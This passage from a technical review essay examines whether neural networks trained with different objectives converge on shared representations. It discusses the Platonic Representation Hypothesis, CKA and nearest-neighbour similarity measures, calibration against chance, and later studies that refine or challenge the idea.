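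Some of this gain may come from the penalty giving the new model an extra target to predict, rather than from preservation. The frozen model reads the complete text, so its representation at a masked position contains information about the missing word. The penalty trains the new model to predict that representation, much as I-JEPA learns to predict the representations of hidden patches.

Peng and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a diffusion model can make good use of features learned by next-token prediction. They also suggest that linguistic representations are universal, whatever order a model generates words in, but their experiment doesn't show that diffusion training would find the same features from scratch. Evidence from LLaDA's early layers suggests that diffusion training may organise features quite differently.

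## Do stronger models converge on one representation whatever their objective?

Peng and colleagues' suggestion that linguistic representations are universal is a narrow form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in objective, training data and modality (the kind of input, such as images or text). Later work supports some convergence between image and language models, but most of it varies the models' size, not their objectives. The studies that compare objectives directly find that they still affect the representations.

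### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues' first reason for expecting convergence is that few representations are good for many tasks. A network that only has to tell cars from birds can ignore colour, and one that only has to name colours can ignore shape. If both networks have to do both tasks, both must represent colour and shape. The second reason is capacity, since a larger network can get closer to the best solution for its objective. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A network with billions of parameters could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and they think this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

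The capacity argument applies to different objectives only if those objectives have similar best solutions. Otherwise, the representations of a network trained to fill in pixels and one trained to match crops could become less alike as the networks get bigger. The argument from the number of tasks is more promising, since a masked autoencoder must solve a new reconstruction problem with every mask, and a contrastive network must tell thousands of pictures apart. But these are two different kinds of task, and they may not favour the same features.

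Huh and colleagues also describe what the models might be converging on. They show that an idealised contrastive learner represents how much more often two things occur together than chance predicts, as InfoNCE does in Shi and colleagues' model. If dogs and lawns each appear 10% of the time, chance predicts that they appear together 1% of the time. If they actually do so 4% of the time, their similarity approaches $\log 4\approx1.39$, up to a constant. If every event had one image and one description, these probabilities would be the same for images and text, so both kinds of model would learn the same similarities, but real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. The argument also covers only certain contrastive losses, and Shi and colleagues' theorem shows that others can give different distances.

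### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks. They also compared which ten images each model placed nearest to each image in a set of 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more of the tasks agreed more with one another about these neighbours. But 60 of the models were convolutional networks trained with contrastive losses, and these differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. Only 17 models, all transformers, covered a range of objectives (supervised classification, MAE, DINO and CLIP). The remaining model was untrained. The trend could therefore largely reflect the quality of the training images.

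They also compared image and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely in which items they placed near each other, although the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. All the language models were trained on next-token prediction, so only the vision models differed in objective, and that difference seemed to matter. CLIP matched the language models most closely, and the match weakened after it was fine-tuned on ImageNet labels.

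### Sixty-four vision models

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared a wider range of objectives. They computed CKA for every pair among 30 supervised, 20 self-supervised and 14 image-text models on 23 datasets, from everyday photographs to tissue samples. For three of the datasets, they also mapped the models so that similar ones lay close together. The image-text models, which were the most alike, formed one cluster and most of the self-supervised models formed another, while architecture and size produced no obvious clusters.

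They also asked whether the pattern of similarities between models carries over from one dataset to another. Suppose three pairs of models have CKAs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on photographs of flowers, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on satellite images. The scores differ, but their correlation is 1, because they are in the same order and evenly spaced on both datasets. Across all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.76. The correlation was highest for comparisons among self-supervised models and lowest for comparisons between image-text and supervised models.

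This doesn't mean that self-supervised models have the most similar features. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie features to particular categories, which makes similarity depend more on what the test images show. They also note that the self-supervised models were trained on very varied tasks. That alone could raise the correlation, because if some pairs of models are very similar on every dataset and others very different, their relative similarity will hardly change.

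The accuracy results challenge Huh and colleagues more directly. Many pairs of accurate models had a low CKA on ImageNet, but accurate models nearly always had similar representations on datasets with a single kind of object, such as flowers or pets. Ciernik and colleagues think that ImageNet's varied objects and backgrounds allow several good strategies, while telling flowers apart depends on a smaller set of features. If so, whether strong models appear to have converged may depend on the dataset used to compare them.

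### Objective or training data?

In this collection of models, the objective and the training data often change together. Every model trained on the 22,000-class ImageNet was supervised, only image-text models had learned from billions of pictures, and no image-text model had learned from ImageNet. The image-text cluster could therefore be due to captions, web data or both. Ciernik and colleagues took a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer trained with each of the three kinds of objective and compared them with the other models. The objective had the same effect for both architectures, but the training data still differed. The comparison between supervised and self-supervised models is better controlled, because most models of both kinds learned from the standard ImageNet pictures.

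Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, separated the effect of the task from that of the training data by keeping the pictures fixed and changing the labels. Each picture contained a shape, a digit and a colour. With the least overlap between tasks, one ResNet-18 learned to name the shape and another the digit. With more overlap, one learned the shape and digit and the other the shape and colour. With the most, both learned all three. The networks' similarity rose with the overlap between their tasks. In other experiments it also rose with the overlap between their training images, and sharing both had the strongest effect. The 2026 version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, reports clear effects in classification but weaker ones in language generation.

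This supports the argument from tasks, but the number of classes also rose from about 10 to 800 as the overlap increased. The networks with the most overlap therefore had harder tasks, which may leave less room for different solutions. All the networks used a classification loss, so the experiment shows that the choice of labels matters but doesn't compare labels with other objectives, such as masked prediction.

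A shared objective can also bring together networks that start from different features. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, froze several encoders, including DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and a ResNet, and trained a predictor on top of each to forecast that encoder's features at the next moment in simulated environments such as a maze. Early in training, the predictors usually agreed less than the encoders did about which inputs were neighbours. Agreement then rose in many cases, especially among predictors built on transformers, while the one built on the ResNet remained different from the others. Because the predictors shared a training objective, the result doesn't show that networks with different objectives would converge.

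### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. One cause is width, because two networks that each have $d$ units responding at random to $n$ inputs have a CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 units and 0.8 for 4,096. The chance level for shared neighbours doesn't depend on width.

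The other cause is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. If each pair of unrelated layers had a 1% chance of scoring above 0.3, the chance that at least one of 100 independent pairs would do so is 63%, and with 400 pairs it is 98%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers.

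To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search over layers. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.09, so the apparent gain from size turns into a slight loss.

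Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which items were close together but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods.

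### Larger test sets

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues question whether these neighbourhoods are really local. Suppose 1% of pictures show cars. In a set of about 1,000, a car's ten nearest neighbours may be the other ten cars in both the image model and the language model. In a set of a million there are 10,000 cars. The ten nearest neighbours in the image model might be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions that name the same make, and the two lists might not overlap. If we count the nearest 10,000 neighbours instead of ten, both lists contain the cars again and the agreement returns.

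Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a language model, OpenLLaMA, by measuring the share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. At $k=10$, this share fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, but it stayed stable when $k$ was always 1% of the set. In a set of a million, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at $k=10$, though they still did at 1%. Even in the original small set, recent language models didn't continue the trend of agreement rising with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing the newer models' average.

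Short captions could explain some of the mismatch, so Koepke and colleagues wrote longer ones for ImageNet pictures with a language model's help. Agreement improved up to about 100 to 250 words and then levelled off. The rank correlation between the two models' distances was 0.75 when they kept only the three largest patterns of variation in each model, and 0.55 when they included the rest. Image and language models thus seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

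### Shared links, different distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Junwon You and colleagues point out that the two measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, You's group used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

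Suppose one model places four images along a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another places them at 0, 2, 5 and 7. Both trees link each image to the next, so they overlap completely, even though the links have lengths 1, 9 and 1 in the first model and 2, 3 and 2 in the second. The overlap therefore measures global structure without requiring equal distances.

After calibration, tree overlap between vision and language models generally increased with model capability, as neighbour overlap did. You's group then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length. With $D_1$ and $D_2$ the lengths after a common rescaling, the weight is

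$$w=\exp\Big(-\frac{|\log D_1-\log D_2|}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. If the lengths are 0.50 and 0.60, the weight is 0.83 at $\tau=1$ and practically zero at $\tau=0.01$. As the tolerance shrank, agreement dropped and the trend with capability flattened, for both neighbours and trees.

The conclusion that models share relations but not distances is reasonable, but the tests with small tolerances are very strict. At the smallest tolerance, 0.0001, a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to almost nothing, so two training runs of the same network might well fail.

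### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they use criteria that require different amounts of agreement. If two models agree on every distance, they must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on each item's nearest neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. Shi and colleagues arrange the criteria in a lattice, where any pair of models that meets one criterion also meets the weaker ones below it. Exact distances are at the top. Neighbour sets and spanning trees are on separate branches lower down, since neither determines the other. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about exact distances, but their evidence comes from near the bottom of the lattice.

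The lattice explains how several of the findings can be true together, but Shi and colleagues also identify problems with the measurements. One is that in Gröger and colleagues' calibration, the highest shuffled score may come from a layer with an unusually high chance level, even if the highest real score comes from a different layer. In this made-up example, the middle layers match best in both models.

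| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Real score, middle layers | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Threshold from middle layers alone | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Calibrated score | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Threshold from the best of all layers | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Calibrated score | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The larger model does better when the layers are fixed in advance, but worse when the comparison searches over all layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum score across layers changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared models at middle depth or at the last layer, calibration didn't reverse the trend. Gröger and colleagues were right that the search inflates raw scores, but their correction can hide real convergence, so it remains open whether the overall geometry converges.

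Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in neighbour agreement to scale. In a larger set, the tenth neighbour is closer. If two models disagree by about 0.1 on each distance, few neighbours change when the tenth is 0.8 away, but many change when it is 0.1 away. Scale can't be the whole explanation, though. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set in the same way for pairs of models with the same modality, agreement stayed far higher than between image and language models.

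The spanning trees also capture less global structure than they seem to, because every tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the four-image example, two of the three links join nearest neighbours, and only the link between the second and third images adds further information. Among the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues tested, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but no trend with model size was established.

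### Which kinds of agreement survive a change of objective?

Researchers have mostly used calibration, tree overlap and strict distance tests to compare vision models with language models, and have tracked how the results change with the language models' size or capability. These tests don't show whether, for example, a masked autoencoder and a contrastive network become more alike as both improve.

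The best evidence on fine neighbourhoods is a control in Koepke and colleagues' study. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder were among the same-modality pairs that still agreed strongly in sets of up to 15 million, with reported values between 0.35 and 0.62. These two models differ in both objective and training data. Different data would normally make them less alike, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that much of the neighbourhood structure survives a change from captions to self-supervision. The finding may not extend to masked autoencoders, whose features classify images by nearest neighbours much less accurately than DINO's. Agreement is also only partial, even between the two contrastive losses that Shi and colleagues compared.

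Overall geometry depends more clearly on the objective, as Ciernik and colleagues' clusters show. Gröger and colleagues' criticisms apply less strongly here, because Ciernik and colleagues compared one chosen layer per model and used 10,000 images for the larger datasets. With that many images, random networks with 1,000 units would have a CKA of only about 0.09. But shuffling wouldn't remove similarity that comes from a shared architecture, so a comparison of objectives would still need untrained networks as a baseline.

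Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why neighbours might survive when distances don't. They model a representation as

$$f(x)=A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big)+\eta$$

where $z$ lists which attributes an input has, $m$ gives their weights, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, $A$ assigns each attribute a direction, and $\eta$ is noise. The attributes are the same for every model, but the weights and directions depend on the objective, among other things.

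A brown dog on a lawn shares two attributes with a black dog on a lawn (dog and lawn) and one with a brown horse in a stable (brown). If every attribute has a weight of 1 and the directions are perpendicular, the brown dog's similarities to the black dog and the horse are 2 and 1. An objective that halves the weight on colour changes them to 2 and 0.25, so the distances change but the black dog is still the nearest neighbour. An objective that triples the weight on colour changes them to 2 and 9, which makes the horse the nearest neighbour. A moderate change in the weights can therefore alter distances without altering which neighbours are nearest, while a large enough change alters both.

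Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract such attributes from image and language models. The extracted features often agreed better across the two modalities than the original representations did, as we would expect if the models share attributes but weight them differently. But they didn't isolate the objective's effect on this weighting, so their explanation of why models with the same objective agree more is still a hypothesis.
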